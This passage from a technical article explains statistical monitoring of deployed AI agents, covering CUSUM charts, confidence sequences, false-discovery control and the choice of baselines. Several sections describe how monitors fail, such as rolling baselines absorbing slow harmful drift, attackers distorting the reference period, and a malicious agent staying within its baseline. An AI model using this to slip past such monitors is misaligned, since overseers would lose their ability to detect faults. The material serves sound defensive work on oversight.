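The CUSUM figures are approximations. With normal scores, a single upper sum would raise a false alarm only about once every 930 days, but counts have more high days than a normal distribution with the same spread, so false alarms come more often. In the 21 days the Shewhart chart takes to detect the change, users undo about 105 more episodes than they would have at the old rate, compared with about 43 in the time CUSUM takes.

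### What a rarer false alarm costs

The allowance k should be half the shift that the operator wants to detect. Suppose the scores are normal and the change would move them by δ standard deviations. One day's evidence for the change is the logarithm of how much more probable its score is after the change than before, which works out to

δ·z_t − δ²/2 = δ·(z_t − δ/2)

Adding up this evidence gives the CUSUM formula with k = δ/2, apart from the constant factor δ. At any moment, W_t measures the evidence that a change has happened, assuming the start date that makes the evidence strongest. For daily counts, epidemiologists use a slightly different allowance, the difference between the two averages divided by the difference of their logarithms (*Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance during the autumn/winter wave*). For a rise from 20 to 25 episodes a day, this gives 22.4,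 almost the same as the 22.2 implied by k = 0.5.

Halme and Koivunen cite a 1986 proof by George Moustakides that no rule with the same average run length as CUSUM has a shorter worst-case delay. The proof assumes that scores are independent and that the operator knows exactly how they are distributed before and after the change. The worst case includes the change coming at the worst possible moment. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation, some other rules were faster than CUSUM when the change came later in the run.

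The theory also gives a price for quiet. If γ is the average run length without a change, then for large γ the delay is at least about

log γ / I

where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores' distributions after and before the change, in natural logarithms. For a normal shift of δ standard deviations it equals δ²/2. The logarithm is good news for operators. To make false alarms ten times rarer, they have to accept an extra delay of about log(10)/I, which is 4.6 observations for a shift of one standard deviation. For the coding agent's rise to 2.5%, it is about four days. But for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation it is about 74 observations, so an operator hunting for slight changes will either put up with false alarms or find out late.

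An operator who knows when trouble is likely can detect it sooner with only slightly more frequent false alarms. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a head start, which sets W to h/2 instead of zero when the chart begins. For a change of one standard deviation that is present from the start, this cuts the average delay from 10.4 to 6.4 observations, while the average time to a false alarm only falls from 465 to 430. The textbook discusses repaired factory machines, but the release of a new agent version is the same situation.

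Researchers have begun to use CUSUM on much shorter time scales. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to the steps of one episode, so that the agent can return to a saved checkpoint before it delivers a wrong answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it to the tokens of one answer, to find where the model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM based on a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onset, while a simpler method that scores each token separately took 31. The factory tables show the same advantage, but this comparison leaves out the onsets that were missed.

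### Looking every day

Many teams don't use control charts at all. They compare the latest figures with the old ones by an ordinary significance test and worry when the result is significant at the 5% level. Such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if someone runs it once. If someone runs it every day for thirty days on fresh data from an unchanged agent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

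1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

A subtler version of the mistake is to test all the data since the last release every morning and stop when the result becomes significant. These tests share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, reaching about 25% after 20 tests and 37% after 100. But it keeps growing, and an operator who continues testing will eventually find a "significant" change in an agent that hasn't changed.

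If the operator knows in advance how many tests there will be, dividing 5% equally among them keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. For thirty daily tests, that allows each about a 0.17% chance. In a one-sided test, this puts the alarm limit 2.9 standard deviations above the baseline, close to the three normally used in a Shewhart chart. But monitoring usually has no planned end, and 5% can't be divided equally among an unlimited number of days.

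Xie recommends methods whose guarantees hold at any time. The best known is the confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true average with 95% probability on any one day chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C_1, C_2, ... with a stronger property:

P( the true average lies in C_t for every t ) ≥ 0.95

With a confidence sequence, the operator can look every hour, stop whenever the result seems clear, or carry on for another month, and the 95% coverage still holds. However, its intervals are wider. After 30 days of data from the coding agent, an ordinary interval for the undo rate extends 0.16 percentage points to either side of the estimate, while a standard confidence sequence, tuned to be narrow at around that time, extends about 0.25 points.

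A control chart with an average run length of 400 days is certain to produce a false alarm eventually if left running, whereas a confidence sequence can keep the chance of ever producing one below 5%.

The usual confidence sequence is slow to detect late changes because it estimates the average over the whole period since monitoring began. If the coding agent runs at 2% for 300 days and then at 2.5%, the earlier days dilute the change, and the interval takes around seven or eight weeks to exclude 2%. CUSUM would take eight or nine days. A confidence sequence is suited to checking whether performance since release has been acceptable overall, while CUSUM is better for finding out whether something has just broken.

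### Adding cheap labels to a few human ones

The score used so far is free to collect, because users undo work without being asked. Often the operator instead wants to know how many answers were wrong, and has to pay people to check. If they check only a few, the interval around the estimated error rate is wide and alarms come late. A language model can check far more answers, but its own errors bias the estimate.

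Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. At each step in their experiments, a person labels one answer and a model labels that answer and 15 others. The estimated error rate for the step is

η·A + (H − η·M)

A is the error rate among the 15 answers according to the model's labels. H is the error on the remaining answer according to the person, and M is the error on that same answer according to the model. If the model is too harsh, it inflates A and M equally on average, so the two effects cancel out. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the labelling model is, as long as people check a random sample of answers. The weight η controls how much the model's labels count. Zhang and colleagues set it from recent data, and it shrinks towards zero if the model's labels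 don't track the human ones.

The method uses the baseline data to compute an upper bound on the normal error rate. It uses a confidence sequence on the live data to compute a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the operator's chosen tolerance. It should therefore not go off for harmless or small changes, unlike an alarm that responds to any departure from the baseline.

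In the question-answering test, the monitored model was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model from Alibaba. The questions became harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, or at around step 530 with the human labels alone.

The added labels cut the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to about 220, a modest gain for 15 extra labels a step. The quality of the labelling model made a larger difference. With the tuned weight, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1, which was still 250 steps after the questions changed. Part of that delay came from averaging over all steps since the start, because the average took 80 steps of harder questions to reach the limit.

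By default, Zhang and colleagues also allowed a fairly generous 25% total chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay the alarms further. In a separate check on unchanged data, the false-alarm rate always stayed below the 15% target set for the live part. In the main test, only the questions changed and the monitored model stayed the same, so the alarm detected a harder mix of cases, not drift. An operator would still need to break down the rise by type of task before looking for a fault in the model.

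### Many charts at once

One chart for the whole service can miss a problem that affects a single user, so an operator may want a chart for each user. With 200 users, three-sigma charts produce on average 200 × 0.0027 = 0.54 false alarms a day, or about one every two days. If the operator monitors ten scores per user, there are about five a day.

The coding agent's false alarm rate would be higher than the textbook rate, which assumes normally distributed scores. A typical user runs five episodes a day and undoes one every ten days. Three standard deviations above that average is about 1.04 undone episodes a day, so two on the same day would set off the alarm. This happens by chance on 0.38% of user-days, or about three false alarms every four days across the 200 users.

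Wider limits on every chart reduce the number of false alarms but make each chart slower. Another approach is to control the proportion of alarms that are false. The false discovery rate is the expected value of

V / max(1, R)

where R is the number of users whom the operator flags as changed and V is the number of those who haven't changed. Halme and Koivunen point out that an average run length for each chart only controls how many false alarms there are in a given period. It gives no control over their share among all alarms, which is probably what the people who investigate them care about.

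The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Suppose that once a month the operator computes a p-value for each user, meaning the chance that an unchanged user would have undone at least as many episodes. The operator ranks the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p_(i) ≤ i × q / 200

where i is the rank and q is the false discovery rate the operator accepts. That user and everyone ranked above them get flagged. With q = 10%, a lone user needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less, which for 150 episodes a month at a normal rate of 2% means 11 undone episodes instead of the usual three. But if two users have ten each, both get flagged, and so do seven users with nine each. The more users seem to have changed, the less evidence the procedure needs for each of them, because a few false alarms among many real ones are tolerable. A user whose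 undo rate has merely doubled, to six episodes a month, will usually go unnoticed. The procedure limits false alarms, but it can't make up for a lack of data.

This guarantee holds for a single review. For monitoring that continues indefinitely, *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any set of charts with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. The proof considers a case where no user ever changes and the operator waits for the first alarm before writing a report. Because the average run length is finite, an alarm will eventually come, and every user in that report will be a false discovery. A longer but still finite average run length delays the report without reducing the proportion of false discoveries in it.

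Their compromise, "error over patience", limits the ratio of the error to the expected duration of monitoring. An operator who will accept a false discovery rate of 10% over an expected 90 days sets the limit at 0.1/90, or 1/900 per day. This also ensures that the average time to the first false alarm among the 200 users is at least 900 days. To stay within the limit, Dandapanthula and Ramdas keep a running measure of evidence for each user, similar to a CUSUM, and apply a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these measures every day. Their method doesn't require users to be independent of one another, which is useful for agents because one faulty release can affect many users on the same day. But it needs more evidence than a single alarm for the whole service, because it has to identify which users have changed.

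When a change is likely to affect all users, pooling their data makes it much easier to detect than charting each user separately. Şenol (2026) calculated the gain in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time and the operator tracks its accuracy over the last 20 turns of a conversation. If the operator checks once, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, accuracy must fall by at least 24 percentage points for the operator to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Pooling six conversations reduces this to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5, because the smallest detectable drop shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. If the operator checks after each of 67 turns and divides the 5% false-alarm chance among those checks, the figures rise to 38, 15 and 9 points.

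Şenol also simulated the detectors used in the experiments, with even less favourable results. In a single 100-turn conversation, they reliably detected only drops of about 50 points. In purpose-built test conversations, where three fairly small models had to keep track of budgets, stock and the like, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Scores that can be computed without knowing the correct answers barely changed. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers even rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as the model settled into wrong answers, so no threshold for a drop in similarity would have caught the decline.

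The same paper also shows that testing an alarm on a few unchanged streams cannot establish that its false-alarm rate is low. If none of n unchanged streams sets off the alarm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That bound is 78% for two streams and 22% for twelve. It takes 59 streams without a false alarm to bring it below 5%.

### Episodes that depend on one another

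The run lengths above assume independent observations, but an agent's episodes are not independent. Suppose users of the coding agent always undid work in pairs, because one misunderstanding spoils two tasks. If the daily average were still 20 undone episodes, or ten pairs, days with 34 or more would come about every 37 days, instead of every 400 days with independent episodes. There would be eleven times as many false alarms, even though the agent is just as stable.

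To correct for dependence within a day, the operator should measure the standard deviation from the daily counts in the baseline period rather than calculate it from the undo rate. In this example the measured value would be about 6.3 instead of 4.4, which would raise the limit.

Dependence between days takes more work to handle. If a difficult project keeps several users busy all week, a high count today makes a high count tomorrow more likely. CUSUM is especially sensitive to this because it adds up runs of high counts. If the correlation is 0.3 between consecutive days and lower between days further apart, the average time to a false alarm for a single upper sum falls from about 930 observations to roughly 100.

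Weiß, Steuer and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteed Conditional ARL Performance in the Presence of Autocorrelation*, name two common remedies. One is to keep the chart and widen its limits until the false-alarm rate is right. The other is to fit a model that predicts each day's score from previous days, and to chart the prediction errors. The second remedy fits Xie's suggestion, for language models, to look for a change in how the score behaves given its past. Its drawback is that after the agent gets worse, the model's predictions partly follow the new level. With a day-to-day correlation of 0.3, the errors show only 70% of a lasting shift from the second day on.

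Widening the limits is probably easier for most operators, since they can find the right threshold by trial. They cut the baseline record into whole weeks, join the weeks in random order many times, run the chart on each artificial history and raise the threshold until false alarms are as rare as they want. Keeping weeks whole preserves most of the dependence between days. Shuffling single days would destroy it and make false alarms look rarer than they are.

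Weekly cycles are a predictable form of dependence. Suppose the coding agent's 7,000 weekly episodes consist of 1,300 on each weekday and 250 on each weekend day. If the undo rate stays at 2%, users undo 26 episodes on a typical weekday and five on a typical Saturday. A fixed daily limit of 34 then gives a false alarm about every three weeks. But if the agent broke on a Saturday and the undo rate tripled, the count would be about 15 and the alarm would not go off.

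Disease surveillance has the same problem because many clinics close at weekends. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, tested simple corrections on daily visit counts from US military clinics and hospital emergency departments. They added artificial cases to the real data and measured how often the system detected these additions, with alerts held to 1% of days. At the military clinics, where each weekend day had only 3% to 4% of the week's visits, the original method detected 41% of the additions. Four changes raised this to 82%: measuring the monitored visits as a share of all visits, raising the minimum for the standard deviation from 0.2 to 1, lengthening the baseline from 7 to 28 days, and comparing weekdays only with weekdays.

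Raising the minimum for the estimated spread gave the largest gain, 27 percentage points. With the old minimum, a few quiet days in a row could make the estimate so small that one extra patient set off an alert. Comparing weekdays with weekdays added less than three points once the other changes were in place. It lowered detection from 65% to 62% for the emergency departments, which are equally busy all week, because the system had to use older data. An operator should therefore check that a weekly cycle exists before correcting for it.

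For the coding agent, the most important correction is to allow for the day's volume. If n_t is the number of episodes on day t, x_t the number undone and p the baseline rate, the operator charts

z_t = (x_t − n_t·p) / √( n_t·p·(1 − p) )

A weekday with 26 undone episodes out of 1,300 and a Saturday with 5 out of 250 then both give z_t = 0. If episodes cluster, the denominator needs the same correction as before, using the spread measured on real days of similar volume. If weekend users bring different work and their normal undo rate isn't 2%, p needs separate values for weekdays and weekends.

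## Choosing the baseline

The coding agent's normal undo rate of 2% has to come from some record of past behaviour, and the choice of record determines which changes can set off an alarm. There are five common choices:

| Baseline | What counts as normal | What can go unnoticed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Behaviour in one past period | Faults that were already there in that period | The agent or its work changes for good reasons, and the alarms don't stop |
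| Rolling | The last few days or weeks | Slow change, and any lasting change older than the window | Trouble builds up gradually |
| Reset at each approved version | The current version's early behaviour | Small losses that add up over many versions | New versions come too often to collect a baseline for each |
| Similar agents | What comparable agents do at the same time | A change that affects the whole group | The agents in the group do different work |
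| Own history with one user | What this agent used to do for this user | Problems that began on the first day | The pair has few episodes, or the user's work changes |

### A slow drift under two baselines

Suppose a monitored score rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day. For the coding agent, that means about 0.09 more undone episodes each day, which nobody would notice from one day to the next.

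With a frozen baseline, the gap grows by 0.02 standard deviations a day, so an average day reaches the three-sigma limit after 150 days, when users undo about 33 episodes a day instead of 20. Because daily scores vary, a single high day will typically set off the alarm around day 60. A CUSUM with the usual settings would raise the alarm after about six weeks.

With a 30-day rolling baseline, the operator compares today's score with the average of the previous 30 days. Yesterday's level was 0.02 lower than today's, the day before's was 0.04 lower, and so on back to 0.60, so the expected gap is

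0.02 × (1 + 2 + ... + 30) / 30 = 0.02 × 15.5 = 0.31

This gap stays constant, so after a year, when users undo about 52 episodes a day, it is no larger than it was in the second month. A three-sigma chart is not expected to raise an alarm over a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. It will still raise one by chance about every 135 days instead of every 160, but no operator would notice that difference.

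A longer window helps because the gap grows with the window's length. With a 90-day window, the gap is 0.91, which exceeds the daily allowance of 0.5 in a typical CUSUM. The CUSUM would then raise an alarm within about two weeks of the gap reaching that size. With the 30-day window, the gap is smaller than the allowance, and the CUSUM would take roughly 100 days on average to raise an alarm, even ignoring noise in the baseline.

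A steady trend also widens a rolling chart's limits, because it adds to the spread of scores within the window. If the score drifted five times as fast, at 0.1 standard deviations a day, a 30-day rolling chart would raise an alarm only about once every two months, and in that time the score would move by six standard deviations. The operator can avoid most of this widening by estimating the spread from the differences between consecutive days, which a slow trend hardly affects. The chart would then raise an alarm about every ten days for the same drift.

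### When the agent is supposed to learn

A frozen baseline has the opposite weakness because it cannot accommodate legitimate change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared the two kinds of baseline on simulated agents that learn. The five agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and each had a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and ten had answers that changed occasionally, as the answer to a question about today's weather would. Each agent started with some of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others. At each step, the researchers turned the agents' answers into embeddings and reduced these to a single number describing the group's state.

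Agents that updated their memories did much better on the changing questions than agents that never replaced an old answer, whose accuracy fell to chance level, about 20%. But the updates also moved the group's score. A chart with its baseline fixed at steps 100 to 300 raised repeated alarms afterward, although nothing had gone wrong. A chart with a rolling 200-step baseline stayed mostly within its limits.

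Helm and colleagues also prove that a rolling chart absorbs a lasting shift. Suppose the average score jumps by δ at some step and stays there. Once w more steps have passed, where w is the length of the window, every score in the window comes from after the jump. The alarm depends on

(today's score − window average) / window standard deviation

Adding δ to all the scores leaves this ratio unchanged, so the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate. A CUSUM with a rolling baseline keeps only the evidence it accumulated while the shift was entering the window. Monitoring with a rolling baseline can therefore miss a harmful change that is slow enough.

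Helm and colleagues present this as a trade-off between learning and security, but they prove only part of it. They prove that a rolling chart can miss slow harmful change, under several assumptions about how the change affects the score, and that a frozen chart raises false alarms once legitimate change has moved the score past the chart's limits. They also state in their theorem that a frozen chart detects harmful drift, but they don't prove this, and it can't be true of harm that leaves the score within the limits. They conjecture that no monitor of any kind can both accept legitimate change and detect every attacker.

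The conjecture is plausible for a monitor that uses only the past values of one score, since a legitimate change and a harmful one could produce exactly the same values. But an operator usually has more information. In the simulation, agents that learned normally stayed almost perfectly accurate on the 40 questions with fixed answers, so a fall in accuracy on those questions would point to a fault, even if the rest of the behaviour had changed a lot. This check would miss harm confined to the questions whose answers change, so it reduces the problem but doesn't refute the conjecture.

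The proofs also assume that the scores of an unchanged system are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Helm and colleagues concede that this does not hold in practice or in their own simulation, where the normal score drifts. The assumption is awkward because such drift is the reason for using a rolling baseline. They expect the results to extend to scores whose dependence on one another fades with time. That would handle correlation between neighbouring scores, but probably not an average that keeps moving.

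I think this criticism weakens the absorption result less than the rest, because the result assumes only that the scores after the shift behave like the earlier ones plus a constant. The scores don't have to be independent. Correlation still changes the false-alarm rate, as it does for any control chart.

The simulated charts also had an advantage over any live monitor, because the researchers fitted the group's scores to the whole run, including later steps. A live monitor would need a fixed reference period to define the scores, and an attacker active during that period could distort every later measurement.

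Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends rolling baselines. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises operators to collect two to four weeks of data, then use weekly rolling windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It lists setting a baseline only once, at deployment, as a common mistake, because such a baseline "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". The simulation supports that warning. But AWS also promises early notice of gradual shifts, such as a slowly rising escalation rate, and a short rolling window is especially bad at detecting those. An operator who follows the advice therefore needs a second, older baseline to detect gradual shifts early.

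### Resetting at each approved version

Operators can reset the baseline after a deliberate change to the agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a strict form of this in *Recursive Governance*, a framework for banks. When a vendor releases a new version of the underlying model, the bank suspends the agent, discards its baseline and recent records, and returns it to service only after it has passed validation and has a new baseline. They allow no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers. Their reason is that comparisons with the old model's baseline could produce false alarms or false reassurance. This would be impractical for a product like Cursor's Composer, which can get a new version every five hours.

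Resetting the baseline can hide a decline that is spread over many releases. If each monthly version raises the coding agent's undo rate by 0.2 percentage points and the operator resets the baseline each time, no chart shows a change of more than 0.2 points. After a year, the rate has risen from 2% to 4.4%.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a "bridge test" for this problem. Before a new reference version replaces the old one, the operator compares the two on fresh tasks, using the same measure and the same kind of cases. The replacement goes ahead only if the operator can be confident that the new reference is worse by no more than a tolerance ρ. If Q is a quality score, ε is the loss allowed relative to the current reference and there have been K replacements, then any approved version A satisfies

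Q(A) − Q(original) ≥ −(ε + ρ_1 + ... + ρ_K)

This holds with a preset overall probability. The operator therefore knows how much quality could have been lost, but the total can still be large. With twelve replacements and a tolerance of one percentage point each time, the permitted loss is 13 points.

Small tolerances also take a lot of data to check. Lonkar's planning formula requires several hundred thousand comparisons for a tolerance of one point, because the method assumes almost nothing about the scores and covers an unlimited series of tests. An ordinary one-off test at the 5% level needs about 2,400 episodes of each version to have an 80% chance of clearing a new version that is just as good. Lonkar tried the method only on synthetic numbers, so there is no evidence yet of how it works with a real agent.

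Keeping the original reference alongside the current one takes fewer resources. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) recommends tracking an agent's distance from its previous version and from a stable reference, along with its performance on old evaluations. *RADE* recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh set. The fixed set can reveal losses that accumulate over releases, and the fresh set can reveal problems with requests that users have only recently begun to make.

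### Comparison with similar agents

An operator can also compare an agent with others that do the same job at the same time. Security teams already do this with employees' accounts, and *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) adapts the idea to agents. It specifies a design but reports no tests. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards, and has no official standing. The April 2026 version was due to expire on 17 October.

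In this design, a recognised authority signs a list of the agents in each peer group, with a stated purpose and dates of validity. The signature prevents an agent from claiming to belong to a group whose normal behaviour is more permissive.

Suppose 20 firms each run a copy of the coding agent and one copy drifts by 0.02 standard deviations a day. If the other 19 don't change, the gap between that copy and the rest grows just as it would with a frozen baseline, and no one has to decide which past period was normal. A new copy can also be compared with the others on its first day. If a busy season brings harder work to all the firms, the comparison is roughly unaffected.

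But if the vendor changes the model that all 20 copies use, their behaviour shifts together and no gap appears. This is a serious weakness for AI agents because so many depend on the same few models. Firms also differ. A copy that maintains a bank's 30-year-old code may always have more of its work undone than one at a startup. The operator can partly correct for that by comparing how much each copy's rate has changed instead of the current rates.

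Besides peer comparison, Sharif's draft requires every implementation to keep a short-term baseline and a long-term one, and recommends a rolling 24 hours for the first and 90 days for the second. It treats a large difference between the two as a warning that someone may be shifting the baseline gradually. It also treats an abrupt shift with no signed record of a deployment as a warning, so operators can separate approved changes from unapproved ones.

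Unless the operator corrects for the weekly cycle, the recommended 24-hour window may make the coding agent look abnormally busy at nine every Monday morning, because the previous 24 hours are mostly Sunday. The draft also doesn't specify whether the 90-day window moves. If it does, slow changes will still become part of the baseline, only later than with a shorter window. Sharif acknowledges that the method cannot detect a malicious agent whose behaviour always stays within its baseline, a limit that applies to all five baselines.

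### One agent's history with one user

Some differences between users are permanent. One developer may undo 10% of the agent's work because she likes to try several versions, while another undoes nothing because he repairs mistakes by hand. A baseline drawn from all users would flag her every month and never flag him, even if the agent served him badly. Comparing each agent-user pair with its own past removes these differences, but a typical user undoes only three episodes a month, which is little evidence of what is normal.

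User feedback can inform the baseline. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool for coding agents that compares each user prompt with short reference sentences. Some describe good practice, such as checking that a website works after an update, and others describe mistakes the user has complained about. The tool embeds the prompt and the sentences, finds the three closest matches of each kind, and subtracts the average similarity to the mistakes from the average similarity to the good practices. If the result is low enough, the tool adds a warning to the agent's instructions.

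The user can mark each warning as right or wrong. When the operator updates the tool, a wrong warning multiplies the weight of the bad example behind it by 0.7, and a right one multiplies it by 1.1. A prompt that caused a wrong warning becomes a new good example, and one that caused a right warning becomes a new bad example. The tool then repeats a test on 100 prompts and automatically accepts the new set of examples only if the tool's ability to separate good prompts from bad improves by a preset margin.

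These weights favour fewer warnings, since it takes about four correct warnings to offset one wrong one. If a user has got used to poor work and dismisses warnings about it, the reference examples move towards what that user tolerates. The test before each update gives limited protection, because Wang wrote its 100 prompts in advance and they don't represent any particular user.

A more basic problem is that the tool scores what the user asks for, not what the agent does. An agent could start ignoring its instructions while the user's prompts, and therefore the score, stay the same. The evidence for the tool's accuracy is also thin. Its AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) reached 0.92 on the 100 prompts, but only after Wang added examples based on the tool's mistakes on those same prompts. Wang reports an AUC of 0.83 on separate real prompts in the abstract, but writes in the body of the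 paper that those results are still to come. Wang has not yet studied real users over a long period.

### How long the reference period should be

Any record the operator chooses is a finite sample, so the average and spread computed from it depend partly on chance. A chart with estimated limits can therefore behave differently from the one the operator designed, as *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) points out for factory processes. A longer reference period reduces the error, but the agent may change before it ends.

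For a rolling three-sigma chart with normally distributed, independent scores, Helm and colleagues derive the exact false-alarm rate from the window length w. It is the probability that a variable with Student's t-distribution, with w − 1 degrees of freedom, lies more than 3·√(w/(w+1)) from zero:

| Days in the window | Days with a false alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.1% | 32 days |
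| 14 | 1.2% | 80 days |
| 30 | 0.6% | 160 days |
| 200 | 0.3% | 320 days |
| Baseline known exactly | 0.27% | 370 days |

AWS's advice for agents under active development can be read as recommending a baseline of one week of daily scores. A baseline that short gives more than ten times the textbook number of false alarms, so operators with short baselines need wider alarm limits.

A frozen baseline keeps its chance error for as long as it is in use. After 30 days, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations of the daily score, and about one baseline in three is wrong by at least that much. If the estimate is too low by 0.18, a single upper CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 220 days instead of every 930. If it is too high by 0.18, false alarms almost disappear, but the CUSUM takes about 15 days instead of 10 to detect a rise of one standard deviation. More traffic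 reduces the noise in the daily scores and the baseline in the same proportion, so the standard error stays at 0.18 standard deviations. However, a real change becomes larger relative to the noise, so the operator can use wider limits.

An operator has only one baseline, and it may be unrepresentative. A CUSUM chart threshold that gives the right false-alarm rate on average over all the baselines that might have been collected may therefore give the wrong rate for that one. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) proposes resampling the baseline data many times and setting the threshold so that the chart in use will probably meet its target false-alarm rate. This makes the limits wider and detection slower.

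Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, tried to avoid that cost by continuing to update the estimates after a delay. This made false-alarm rates more consistent and real changes easier to detect than wide limits alone did. *Cautious learning* describes frozen and continually updated baselines as opposite ends of a trade-off between bias and variance, with delayed updates between them.

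In the slow-drift example, a 30-day window that ends 30 days ago would show a gap of 0.91 standard deviations instead of 0.31. The delay also gives the operator time to discover a fault before it enters the baseline. Rolling baselines would still have the same weakness, because an even slower drift would leave only a small gap.

### Checking the reference period for faults

The reference period may include a time when the agent was not working properly. Suppose the coding agent's two-month baseline contains one week in which a broken tool tripled the undone episodes to 60 a day. The average rises from 20 to about 25 and the standard deviation from 4.4 to almost 14, which raises the three-sigma limit from about 33 undone episodes to about 65. If the same fault returned and again caused 60 undone episodes a day, the count would be below the limit and the alarm would not go off.

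Extreme days affect a robust estimate less. If the operator uses the median, and estimates the spread from the median distance to it, the limit in this example is about 36. Contamination can also cause false alarms. *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts* (2018) simulated charts of a process's spread and found that, with ordinary estimates, badly contaminated reference data cut the average time to a false alarm to 78 samples. In another simulation, ordinary estimates gave a false alarm every 38.5 samples on average, while one of the robust estimates gave one every 364, close to the interval the chart was designed for.

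Robust estimates can't help if the fault lasted for the whole reference period, so someone has to look at the episodes themselves. Narayanan and Nagaraj require four checks before a bank accepts a baseline. The test prompts must cover the agent's documented range of tasks, including edge cases. The runs must not vary too much. There must be at least 500 runs for agents in the highest risk tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest. People must read at least 10% of the runs and approve the reasoning. If 2% of 500 runs are faulty and people read a random 50, they will see no faulty runs about 36% of the time, so the human check can find common faults but may miss rare ones.

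Narayanan and Nagaraj also found that it is easy to set the threshold too low by mistake. Their monitor compares the average embedding of 500 baseline runs with that of the latest 100 runs. To estimate how much the two would differ by chance, an operator might split the baseline into halves of 250 and compare those. But the variance of such a difference is proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n and m are the sample sizes. This sum is 0.008 for the halves and 0.012 for the real comparison, so the variance of the real comparison is 50% higher.

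That 50% was enough to make an unchanged agent set off the alarm about 90% of the time, although the target was 5%. Each embedding had 128 numbers, which left little variation in the size of chance differences, so almost every real comparison exceeded a threshold based on the halves. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline, to match the real comparison, fixed the problem. The data were synthetic, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor that compares samples of different sizes.

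### Using several baselines together

The simplest way to handle the trade-off between frozen and rolling baselines is to keep a chart for each. If only the frozen chart raises an alarm, the change either built up slowly or happened long enough ago for the rolling baseline to absorb it, so the operator should look back over months of releases and changes in case mix. If both charts raise an alarm, the cause is probably recent. An alarm on the rolling chart alone suggests a sudden change that stayed within the frozen chart's limits, which could be due to a repair. Two charts raise more false alarms than one, so each needs somewhat wider limits.

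When the frozen chart keeps raising alarms because the agent has legitimately changed, the operator should reset it, but only after a review has established what changed. If the operator approves every reset without a review, the baseline is in effect a slow rolling one, and each reset accepts a shift that may be three standard deviations or more.

Old baselines remain useful after a reset if the operator has kept the episodes as well as the scores. The operator can then, for example, rescore an old period with a new judge or check whether a fault was already present during that period. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes that every behavioural profile list the model version, tools, memory policy, prompts and sampling settings, as well as the period it covers and an expiry date. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for continuous compliance checks, would include the conditions of the original test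 in the baseline. If conditions in use moved too far from those, it would require someone to review whether the baseline still serves its purpose.

Different scores also suit different baselines. A frozen baseline is right for the number of emails deleted without approval and the number of fixed questions answered wrongly, because there is no good reason for either to rise. It is also right for the human-scored items that Li uses to check the judge. The operator can store the original judge's scores for the complete set, so that baseline has no sampling error. The mix of tools, the length of episodes and the number of requests are likely to change as users bring new work. For these, a rolling baseline will prevent many pointless alarms, and the operator can keep an older sample for comparison every few months.

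## Repeating the same test to see whether the agent has changed

When a score from live episodes gets worse, the operator first has to rule out a change in the users and their work. This isn't necessary with a probe, which is a fixed question or task that someone gives the agent repeatedly to compare its answers over time. If the coding agent has to fix the same bug in March and June, in identical copies of one codebase, users can't be the reason for a lower success rate in June. The cause must be in the system, which includes the model, the harness and the servers they run on.

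Repeating a test shows whether the agent has changed only if everything else in the test stays the same. If the agent can search the web during the task, its answers may change because the web has changed. Any language model used as a judge also has to stay the same, though coding tasks with automatic tests don't need one.

The same input doesn't always produce the same answer. A model normally picks each token at random, using probabilities it has computed. Even those probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process many users' requests together and the other requests in the batch affect the arithmetic. The operator therefore has to check whether the difference between old and new answers is larger than this noise.

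### The permutation test

A permutation test can check whether an agent's scores have changed without assuming that they follow any particular distribution. For example, three old answers might score 10, 11 and 12 on some measure, and three new ones 14, 15 and 16.

1. Compute the difference between the two averages, which is 15 − 11 = 4.
2. Put all six scores in one pool and forget which are old and which are new.
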